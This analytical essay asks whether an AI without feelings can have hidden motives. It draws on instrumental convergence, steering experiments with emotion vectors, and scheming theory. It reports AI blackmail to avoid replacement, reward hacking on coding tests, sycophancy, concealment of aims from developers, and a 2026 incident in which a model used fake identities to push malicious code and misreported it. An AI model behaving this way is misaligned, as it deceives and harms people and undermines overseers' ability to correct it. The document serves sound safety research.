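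Elliot's case shows that people need emotion to decide well, but not that every decision-maker does, because human brains evolved to use emotion in making decisions. A chess program evaluates a huge number of moves without Elliot's difficulty because it scores each resulting position and picks the move with the best score. The score marks options as good or bad, as Damasio said emotion does for people, without anyone having to feel anything.

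Some motives are more closely connected to feeling. Envy is partly pain at someone else's good fortune, and a spiteful person hurts others for the satisfaction of it, sometimes harming himself as well. Greed is less clear. It can mean a craving, but people also call a company greedy when it keeps raising prices, without supposing that the company craves anything. A system without feelings would at least not have the craving.

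Heylighen (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that a language model has nothing at stake. A living body has to keep producing its own parts, and it dies if it stops. Natural selection has therefore given organisms ways to tell good from bad before it is too late, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. Heylighen traces both feelings and goals to this need to stay alive. A thirsty animal searches for water, whereas an AI system that loses power stops running. The AI system gets its goals from its users and has no drive of its own to survive or dominate. He concludes that language models have no feelings and no motivation to mislead people.

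This argument is better than just asserting premise 2, because it explains why feelings and goals might go together. But Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever responses score well. If selection for survival gave animals their drives, selection for high scores could give a model dispositions too, though probably different ones.

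Heylighen accepts that a system without feelings can have at least one disposition. He expects AI to be submissive and sycophantic, and he warns that chatbots have encouraged people's paranoid or suicidal thinking. A user who mistook a sycophantic chatbot's agreement for an honest opinion would trust it less if they knew about this tendency.

### Four test cases

The most direct counterexample to premise 2 is Chalmers's imaginary "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the Star Trek species. They consciously see, think and act, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They might still try to advance science, help those around them or look after their own interests, because they judge these goals important.

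A defender of the pleasure theory will reply that Vulcans are impossible, or that they only appear to want things. Chalmers answers that people are motivated to do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that either can occur without the other. This evidence is more persuasive than the thought experiment, but it comes from creatures that can feel. It suggests that they can want a particular thing without liking it, but leaves open whether a creature with no capacity for feeling could want anything. Chalmers concludes that it could, because he finds it hard to see what would prevent it.

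Vulcans are conscious, so they are not a counterexample to Searle's view that malice requires consciousness. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that a being without consciousness could have desires that do not depend on feeling. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, argues that fulfilling a desire could be good for a being with no capacity for consciousness, though under far more restrictive conditions than other arguments suggest. One commenter read him as claiming that desire requires affect, and objected that this excludes much of what people would recognise as their own desires.

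No known human case can settle whether a being without any feelings could have aims, because even people with blunted emotions have some feelings. Psychologists who assess psychopathy look for shallow emotion and manipulativeness, among other traits. Someone with little pity or guilt can charm a widow out of her savings, so a lack of sympathy doesn't prevent manipulation, but he may still enjoy the money and enjoy fooling her. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who has little or no experience of pain, fear or sadness but has many positive experiences. He knows of no actual human being who is a complete Vulcan, with no such feelings at all.

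Few people think that a corporation feels anything, but Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents with beliefs and goals of their own. They reject the objection that a company's aims are just its members' aims, and an invented example shows why. A board of three directors will buy a rival company only if the price is fair and the rival's finances are sound.

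| Director | Is the price fair? | Are the finances sound? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think the price is fair, and most think the finances are sound, but most also oppose the purchase. If the board follows its majority views on the two conditions, the company will buy the rival anyway. So a company that acts consistently may sometimes pursue a plan that most of its directors reject.

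Still, every director has feelings, and without them the directors might not act at all. The corporation example shows that a system can have an aim without having feelings itself, but not that aims could exist if nobody felt anything. AI systems do not show that either, since people with feelings build, train and instruct them.

Almost everyone would agree that a chess program has no feelings. A typical program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best position if its opponent plays as well as possible. If giving up a knight now will win the queen four moves later, the program gives up the knight, and a human opponent who takes it falls into a trap. If she leaves the knight alone, the program changes its plan and still plays to win. By the definition used here, winning is one of its aims.

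The word "trap" makes the program sound more devious than it is. Its calculation assumes that the opponent can work out everything it can, so its plan doesn't depend on her ignorance. She also knows that it is playing to win. The program has an aim without feelings and a plan that it doesn't announce, but no hidden motive. To have one, it would need an aim that people don't know about, and to hide that aim deliberately, it would also have to take account of what they know.

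### Why a system might hide an aim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system could, for example, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

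The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold a complex goal, and he adds that giving a system a particular goal might be hard in practice. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but does not depend on it. If the thesis is right, the people in Myers and Everett's experiments had no good reason to expect a machine to have better motives just because it was more intelligent.

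A second thesis, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. An agent with a goal for next year can usually do more to achieve that goal if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a future version with different goals would stop working toward the present ones.

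None of this requires an urge. Bostrom dislikes the term "AI drives" because it suggests that the system feels one. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want.

Concealment can be an instrumental goal in the same way. Suppose an assistant has acquired the aim of keeping people in conversation, and its developer would probably retrain it if the developer found out. Say the assistant has a 10 percent chance of keeping the aim if the aim is obvious and an 80 percent chance if it hides it, and that it achieves nothing once retrained. Even with no fear of retraining, the assistant then has reason to hide the aim as long as the expected loss from hiding it is less than 70 percent of what the assistant would achieve if left alone.

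The argument holds only if the system has an aim that extends beyond the current reply, some grasp of what its developer knows and would do, and a way to influence what the developer knows. A system that aims only to finish the present sentence has little to protect. Even a system that meets these conditions may do better by being open than by hiding its aims. Bostrom notes that an agent might really change its own goals to win trust, for instance by making it a final goal to honour its agreements and letting its partners verify this. This works only if the partners can verify the change, and Maria can't inspect her assistant's goals.

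Critics think that writers on AI risk have drawn too much from instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential threat from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems establish that version. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

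*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional. It lists strategically managing oversight among the steps that could help a system succeed. It also cites work arguing that agents with different goals may naturally choose different intermediate steps.

These are serious objections to the prediction that advanced AI will seek power, but they matter less for the claim that a system without feelings has no hidden motives. That claim is unsafe if there is even one plausible way for such a system to have one. The objections do mean that nobody can infer from the theory alone that Maria's assistant is hiding anything. Researchers have to look at what models do to find out, and some have observed models concealing their aims in experiments.

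Heylighen rejects both of Bostrom's theses for language models. He argues that a system with intelligence but no values could not tell which of countless possible facts and actions were relevant, and that no physical computer could evaluate them all. He says language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the texts they learn from. He may be right that a language model is unlikely to end up caring only about grains of sand. But those texts also include sales scripts, flattery and letters from swindlers, so a model that learned its values from them could also have learned to sell, flatter and swindle.

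### Do language models want anything?

Even if a system without feelings could have desires, today's language models might not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that desires are possible for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with other components, such as a memory and a way to act on its plans. Language agents represent beliefs and goals in ordinary sentences and are designed to act on them. They therefore satisfy many theories, including Jerry Fodor's, on which a desire is an internal representation with the right role in producing behaviour. The main doubt comes from psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the workings that psychology discovers. They may not credit language agents with desires, because the agents' inner workings are so different from those of humans.

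Frankish is more sceptical, even though he chose to use Dennett's generous test. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, and it replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv. It then worked out that Balzac had not been in Rome that day, and told him which town a fan called Sally should visit to see where her favourite author had married. Frankish thinks the best way to predict these answers is to attribute to ChatGPT a belief about the wedding.

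Frankish argues that a language model lacks most desires, because Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. He credits it with just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, the assistant that tells Maria it is sorry is making a good move in the game, not trying to comfort her. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

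If he is right, a chatbot has hardly any motive to hide. But Dennett's standard is predictive success, and supposing that a chatbot only aims to play the chat game may not always predict its behaviour best. If Maria's assistant kept finding new ways to delay her departure, an observer would predict its replies better by supposing that it aimed to keep her there. Frankish was also writing only about systems that exchange text. Coding agents now break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. "It wants to get the program working" predicts this behaviour better than "it wants to chat".

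Sceptics can point out that the coding agent gets its goal from the user's instructions, and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. A bigger problem is that slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which suggests a mix of habits from training and instructions more than a single aim.

This has two possible answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent whose aims last only until the conversation ends, but that agent could still have a motive that matters to Maria this evening. Or the varying replies may all serve one stable aim, such as pleasing whoever is asking, and the model may sometimes say things that conflict with what it believes. In that case, the inconsistency would be a sign of a hidden motive. Researchers would have to test both possibilities.

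In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects on different grounds. A language model calculates probabilities and samples from them, and Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice. He also argues that the model's outputs are not guided by reasons and get their meaning from humans. He concludes that language models are not genuine agents and cannot bear moral responsibility. All of this could be true of a system that has an aim in the sense used here. For example, a guided missile turns when its target turns, even though it makes no commitments and bears no blame.

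*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets consciousness aside and treats motivation as something that organises behaviour. The researchers had models rate their motivation before and after a task, and compared the ratings with performance and effort. They also offered each model pairs of tasks and recorded its choices. The choices are better evidence than the ratings, because a model trained on human writing can imitate how motivated people talk.

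If premise 2 is right and wanting requires feeling, then evidence that a system wants something is also evidence that it feels something. People who accept premise 2 therefore have to weigh any signs that the assistant is pursuing a goal before they accept premise 3. They can't assume that the assistant feels nothing because it is a machine, and then dismiss those signs on that basis.

### Which hidden motives would a lack of feelings rule out?

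If Maria's assistant does feel nothing, then it isn't keeping her online out of loneliness, and it doesn't resent the sister she wants to call. It could not feel envy, spite, greed or fear of being switched off. Ruling out these motives is useful, because people have good reason to watch for them in one another.

Some human motives have counterparts that involve no feeling. A system could resist being switched off because it can't finish its task while it is off, or gather money because money is useful for the task. It could also harm someone without ill will because they were in the way. Spite is harder to match without feeling, because a spiteful person wants the harm for its own sake. A system without feelings would need to have harm as a final goal. Bostrom's thesis allows this, but few developers would have a reason to reward it.

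The possible motives in Maria's case were less dramatic, and none of them required the assistant to feel anything, whether they lay in the model, the training process or the company. Without feelings, the assistant would also lack the affection, pity and guilt that often stop people from exploiting someone in distress.

An assistant without feelings cannot be motivated by felt fear or resentment. It could still have functional emotions that resemble them, and a user who knew for certain that it felt nothing would not know whether it had such functional emotions.

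## Do current language models have states that work like feelings?

Premise 3 of the reassuring argument is that an AI assistant feels nothing. No existing test can settle whether that is true. People judge what others feel mostly from what they say and do, but a model trained on human writing will use the language of feeling whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can still look for functional emotions, which are internal states that influence behaviour as emotions would. Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most detailed search for them so far.

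### Finding an emotion in a model's numbers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in many layers before it produces the next word. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular emotions, whatever the text is about.

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. Because every emotion had the same topics, a pattern found only in the "desperate" stories was unlikely to come from a difference in topics, such as more stories about debt.

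The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be apparent yet, and averaged the rest. To get the vector for desperation, they took the average for the desperate stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. In a toy model with two activations, if the desperate stories averaged (5, 2) and the overall average was (3, 2), the vector would be (2, 0). The further a new text moves the activations in that direction, the more strongly it activates the vector.

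Some of what the vectors picked up had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model, found the main patterns that together accounted for half of the variation, and removed those patterns from the emotion vectors.

One check used a cheerful message from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and wanted help getting more because the pain was gone. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as happy. The vector evidently responds to what a situation means, not just to gloomy words.

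The vectors also form a sensible map, with grief close to sadness and far from joy. The main axis separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and correlates with human ratings at 0.81. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pre-trained, and got a correlation of 0.72. But much of the map was already present in the fixed numbers that represent each word before the model processes any context. A thesaurus also puts grief near sadness, so the map alone is poor evidence of anything like an emotion. It matters more whether the vectors affect what the model does.

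### Steering a model toward desperation

To find out, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it processes text. If the model's behaviour then changes, the vector is at least part of the cause.

The researchers first tested this on preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector.

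The researchers then steered the model with 35 vectors while it processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Vectors that had better predicted the model's preferences also tended to shift them more, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors. The vectors therefore influence which activities the model says it prefers, although it never had to carry any of them out.

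The blackmail test was closer to real conduct. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. The company's emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it the opposite way lowered it to zero. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

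Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that steering toward either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant state in general can't be the explanation.

A functional emotion is also different from a goal. In this test, desperation made the model more willing to use a threat to prevent its replacement, but desperation isn't directed at any outcome of its own. Someone who knew an assistant's goals would therefore still not know how far it might go to achieve them.

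Attempts to repeat the blackmail result in Google's open models have given less clear results. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* describes a test of Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed 67 percent of the time without steering, 13 percent when steered toward calm and 80 percent when steered toward desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, all in one scenario. The fall to 13 percent is unlikely to be chance, but the rise to 80 percent could easily be. In *Gemotions*, a similar test of Gemma 4 31B, the rate was 86 percent without steering and stayed between 82 and 91 percent with it. Steering toward desperation could not have raised such a high rate by much, but steering toward calm could have lowered it a lot and did not.

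### Cheating in a calm voice

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that relied on it. The shortcut passed the tests but would not work for lists in general. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

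The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Steering toward desperation increased cheating, and steering toward calm reduced it.

The state did not always show in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its reasoning was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical. A calm tone therefore does not prove that such a state is absent. If Maria's assistant recommends the paid plan in measured sentences, she can't tell from them what is influencing the recommendation.

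Asking the assistant how it feels might not help her either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that added pain or sadness vectors to three small language models and tried five ways of getting them to report the state. None of the five made the models name pain significantly more often than the text alone did. Larger models may be better at reporting such states, but the result is a reason not to treat an assistant's "I'm fine" as a reliable measure of its state.

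In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between desperation and cheating in the language model Qwen. Steering Qwen away from desperation reduced cheating from 97 to 64 percent on one impossible programming task, and steering it toward desperation raised cheating from 41 to 83 percent on another. But in one of their tests with another model, Gemma, steering with desperation made no difference, perhaps because the instructions didn't clearly forbid copying a competitor's work. The steering that worked in Qwen was about ten times as strong as the natural rise in the model's sense of failure before it cheated. The researchers conclude that natural variation in this state probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

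Their main experiment leaves it unclear whether desperation is the right name for the state. They told models to write stories about everyday tasks going badly, such as trying to get a soufflé to rise, without using emotional words, and built a "task badness" vector from the stories. Subtracting this vector reduced Qwen's cheating to 39 percent, a larger effect than the desperation vector had.

That fits an alternative that Peiris (2026) had proposed in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The model may represent that an agent is running out of options, and the "desperate" vector may capture this only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris cites the composed cheating as evidence, arguing that real functional desperation should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. This isn't very convincing, because a desperate person can also forge a signature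 calmly.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split their vector into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion vectors and a part that did not. Cheating fell to 33 percent when they subtracted the emotional part, compared with 70 percent when they subtracted the rest. So emotion is probably more than a by-product here, though the emotion vectors come from stories about situations, which makes it hard to separate emotions from situations.

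The difference matters for detecting hidden motives. Peiris discusses an episode from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model deliberately widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic examined that episode with other tools and did not report what the emotion vectors showed. If Peiris is right, a model could conceal something while its emotion vectors stayed flat, and anyone monitoring only those vectors would miss it.

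### Warmth before the first word

The study is also relevant to the argument from sympathy. Anthropic's researchers wrote eight user messages whose mood differed from the one they expected in the reply. One user had lost a job after fifteen years, another had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, a third complained that the last answer was useless, and a fourth had just learned that honey from Egyptian tombs is still edible. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply began than at the end of the user's message.

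Emotion vectors measured just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better than those measured at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The model seems to prepare a caring reply before it starts writing, rather than only echoing the user's mood. This is evidence that an assistant's sympathy is more than a stock phrase.

It doesn't follow that Maria's assistant cares about her. The vector rises for ancient honey as well as for a lost job, so its rise alone isn't evidence that her news affected the assistant in any special way. Similarly, a flight attendant's warmth toward every passenger may be a real and stable disposition, but a passenger learns little from it about what the attendant thinks of him.

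Even a state that works like affection may not lead to good advice. Williams notes that when the researchers steered the model toward "loving", it became more sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that suppressing pleasant emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. These experiments changed the vectors artificially, so they don't show that Claude's ordinary level of warmth distorts its advice. But they undermine premise 3 of the sympathy argument, that whoever cares about someone acts in good faith toward them, because the state behind this model's caring tone can encourage flattery.

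Less friendly states can also benefit users. One user asked for help increasing engagement among young people on low incomes who tended to spend a lot. Anthropic reports that the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, which identified the request as harmful. Maria might be better off with an assistant that reacted this way to a system message about selling to distressed users than with one that was merely warm to her.

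### Emotions or ideas of emotions?

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross doubt that any of these states should be called a functional emotion. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person deals with it. A frightened hiker who hears a growl notices little else, decides faster and gets ready to run. Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude does some of the interpreting. But they say that its vectors merely influence the output, as any other feature of the context would, and don't narrow Claude's attention or speed up its decisions. They conclude that the model has learned to represent concepts of emotions.

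They also point out that neuroscientists have not found a consistent pattern of brain activity for each human emotion, so a single, stable vector for fear looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like being afraid. But the stability may come partly from Anthropic's method. Anthropic averaged 1,200 stories for each emotion, which would yield one vector per emotion even if the individual cases varied a great deal.

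Their objection about reorganisation is stronger, but it mainly shows that evidence is missing, not that the effect is absent. They argue correctly that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but which earlier words affect the next one depends on the text, so a vector could in principle narrow the model's focus. Williams writes that moods bias what people notice and remember, how they interpret ambiguous events and how strongly they react to losses. None of the three main studies he reviews, including Anthropic's, tested whether the states they found do the same in language models.

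In one of those studies, Han and colleagues did change how a small model worked. When they steered it toward a state associated with failure, it began to interrupt its calculations, express doubt about them and start again, and it became less confident in its answers. Williams warns against reading this as distress, since a chess player can keep track of a losing position without being upset about it.

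Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors differ from human emotions in important ways. A person's fear is their own and usually lasts for a while, whereas the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next phrase. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, they track the sailor's fear and may return to tracking Claude's own reactions at the end. Claude could keep track of an emotional state by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation, but the researchers found no sign of a persistent one.

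The model also uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and only later for Alex. Being sad is different from thinking that a friend is sad, and Williams argues that the vectors could be closer to beliefs about the assistant's emotions than to the model's own emotions. He compares this to an actor who keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain.

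He concludes that nobody has established whether language models have states that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings. His standard is stricter than the definition of functional emotion used here, which the "desperate" vector meets in the blackmail and cheating tests.

An AI system that is only playing the role of a blackmailer can still send a real threat if it has access to a company's email, so whether it has genuine functional emotions may not seem to matter to the person threatened. Williams agrees that role-play could do plenty of damage, but he says the distinction still matters for safety because researchers would expect trouble in different situations, and try different remedies, depending on which explanation was right.

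### Is anything felt?

None of these experiments shows that Claude feels desperate or loving, and Anthropic says so. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what desperate people write and do, so a representation of desperation would help it whether or not it felt desperate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses a reading in which the vectors are evidence of what models have imitated rather than of consciousness.

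Reading the vectors directly doesn't solve this problem. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that the emotion vectors of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, indicated more joy and less fear when a question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team. The introduction may have changed how the model felt, or only the character it was playing.

Premise 3 could therefore still be true, but it is less reassuring than it seems. People who say that a machine has no feelings often mean that nothing like panic or affection could influence what it does. The steering experiments are evidence that something like these states can influence an AI system's behavior, even if Suleyman is right that no AI system feels anything.

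## Can training give a model an aim that it conceals?

A hidden motive inside a model would have to be an aim. Desperation may make the model more likely to cheat, but it doesn't give the model an aim to cheat for. Some AI safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which training gives a model an aim nobody intended and the model conceals it by behaving well.

### The wrong aim from the right rewards

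*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system's makers optimised it to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to stop leaks. Many trained systems are similar. A network that labels photographs, for example, has learned to label them accurately without pursuing accuracy. But training can also produce a system that compares possible actions and picks the ones that do best by some standard, because this kind of planning helps it score well.

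The developer chooses the standard for scoring a system in training, but not the standard the system ends up using. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores a point only for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will get the same score in every training maze, so the scores don't favour either. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the trained program may navigate as skilfully as before but head for the red objects instead of the doors.

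Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. But people use their brains for aims of their own, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, because evolution is more complicated. The maze is a better example because it needs only two aims that happen to coincide during training.

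### From a wrong aim to a concealed one

The maze program hides nothing. It would walk up to a red vase in front of the whole laboratory. For the aim to be concealed, more has to be true, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in *Scheming AIs* (2023) whether advanced AI is likely to get that far. The argument has four steps:

1. Training gives the model an aim that differs from the intended one.
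2. The model has information about its situation, including that it is in training, what scores well there, and that low scores lead to changes in the model.
3. The model's aim extends to what happens after the present task.
4. Behaving well in training is the best way to keep the aim from being changed, so the model behaves well.

Suppose the maze program aims to reach as many red things as possible over the coming year, and has learned how its developer tests it. Today's maze contains a blue door and a red vase. If the program goes to the vase, it reaches one red thing, but the developer notices the mistake and retrains it. If it goes to the door, it passes the test and can reach perhaps 300 red things in later mazes. A program that compares these totals will go to the door, so the developer will see the same behavior as if it aimed for doors.

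Without any knowledge of the test, or with an aim that covered only today's maze, the program would go to the vase.

Carlsmith separates two kinds of AI that might fake good behaviour. A "training gamer" understands how it is being trained and aims for a high score on the task at hand, so it fakes good behaviour only where faking scores well. A "schemer" also understands its training and aims for a high score, but as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Neither has to behave well by ordinary standards even during training, since both will flatter reviewers who reward flattery.

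He takes schemers seriously partly because so many aims would lead to scheming. If a good training record is useful for gaining power, and power is useful for most aims, then a model with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to score well. A model that scores well without scheming needs an aim much closer to what the developer rewards. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible aims is little evidence of which ones training will find. A trained language model rarely writes gibberish, for example, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The argument does show that models with many different aims could score well, so a high score rules out few of those aims.

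### Does any step require feeling?

None of the four steps mentions feeling, but some of the vocabulary may suggest it. Carlsmith's term "situational awareness" sounds like consciousness, but he defines it as the model's understanding of its training process. The argument only requires that information about training affect what the model does, as news of a closed road affects the route a satnav picks. Searle might deny that this is real understanding, but the maze program would still go to the blue door.

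A system can protect its aim without having feelings. A chess program protects its king without fearing checkmate, and a program that plans for next year can avoid being retrained in the same way, provided its plans cover that possibility. A more serious doubt arises here because people who protect something usually care about it and fear losing it, so a system without feelings might seem to have no reason to protect its aim. Heylighen's claim that a language model has nothing at stake suggests the same conclusion.

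"Scheming" and "faking" also suggest a nervous conspirator, who might blush or lose his nerve. A system without feelings wouldn't get nervous, so if anything, people would have fewer of the usual signs that it was lying.

The steps do require abilities and a certain kind of aim, and a sceptic has better grounds to doubt that a model would have these. Frankish's chatbot, whose only aim is to make a good move in the chat game, has no aim that extends beyond the conversation. Developers also score models mainly on separate tasks, so it is not obvious why a model would learn an aim about next year. The argument is that if a model did acquire such an aim, its scores might not reveal it, which does not prove that any model will acquire one.

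### An unplanned test in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, came across deception while measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of those attempts, a model acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

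In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" while trying to put the harmful code back. The maintainer refused, and Mythos 5 was still pressing when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

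The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the public cannot get the models in that form. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed to be told. In some runs, including the most serious one, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs a model acted this way even though it could have solved the task as intended.

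Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen a model manipulate real people in this way before.

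### Did the model take the people for characters?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Bluffing in poker isn't dishonest, because it is part of the game. If the model had really taken the maintainer for a character in a game, its conduct would look more like a mistake than a lie.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it questions about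 the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, which gave strong evidence that a real person would suffer. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's replays suggest that timing mattered. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the run. That figure fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests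 that the attack had a kind of momentum.

This may explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since its replays began when the attack was already under way. The teams also changed different things. AISI mostly added evidence and let the model draw its own conclusion, while Anthropic put the concern about harm into the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 seems to have been able to consider the danger to real people, but often did not do so unprompted.

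Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the real year. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Other models, including some less capable ones, gave such reasons less often, so lack of ability alone probably doesn't explain them.

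The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". In people, the phrase usually implies a wish, such as a smoker's wish to believe the studies are wrong. The evidence here shows only that the errors all lean in one direction, which could happen without the model wishing for anything. Training could have strengthened reasoning that ends in "carry on" because carrying on completes the task more often.

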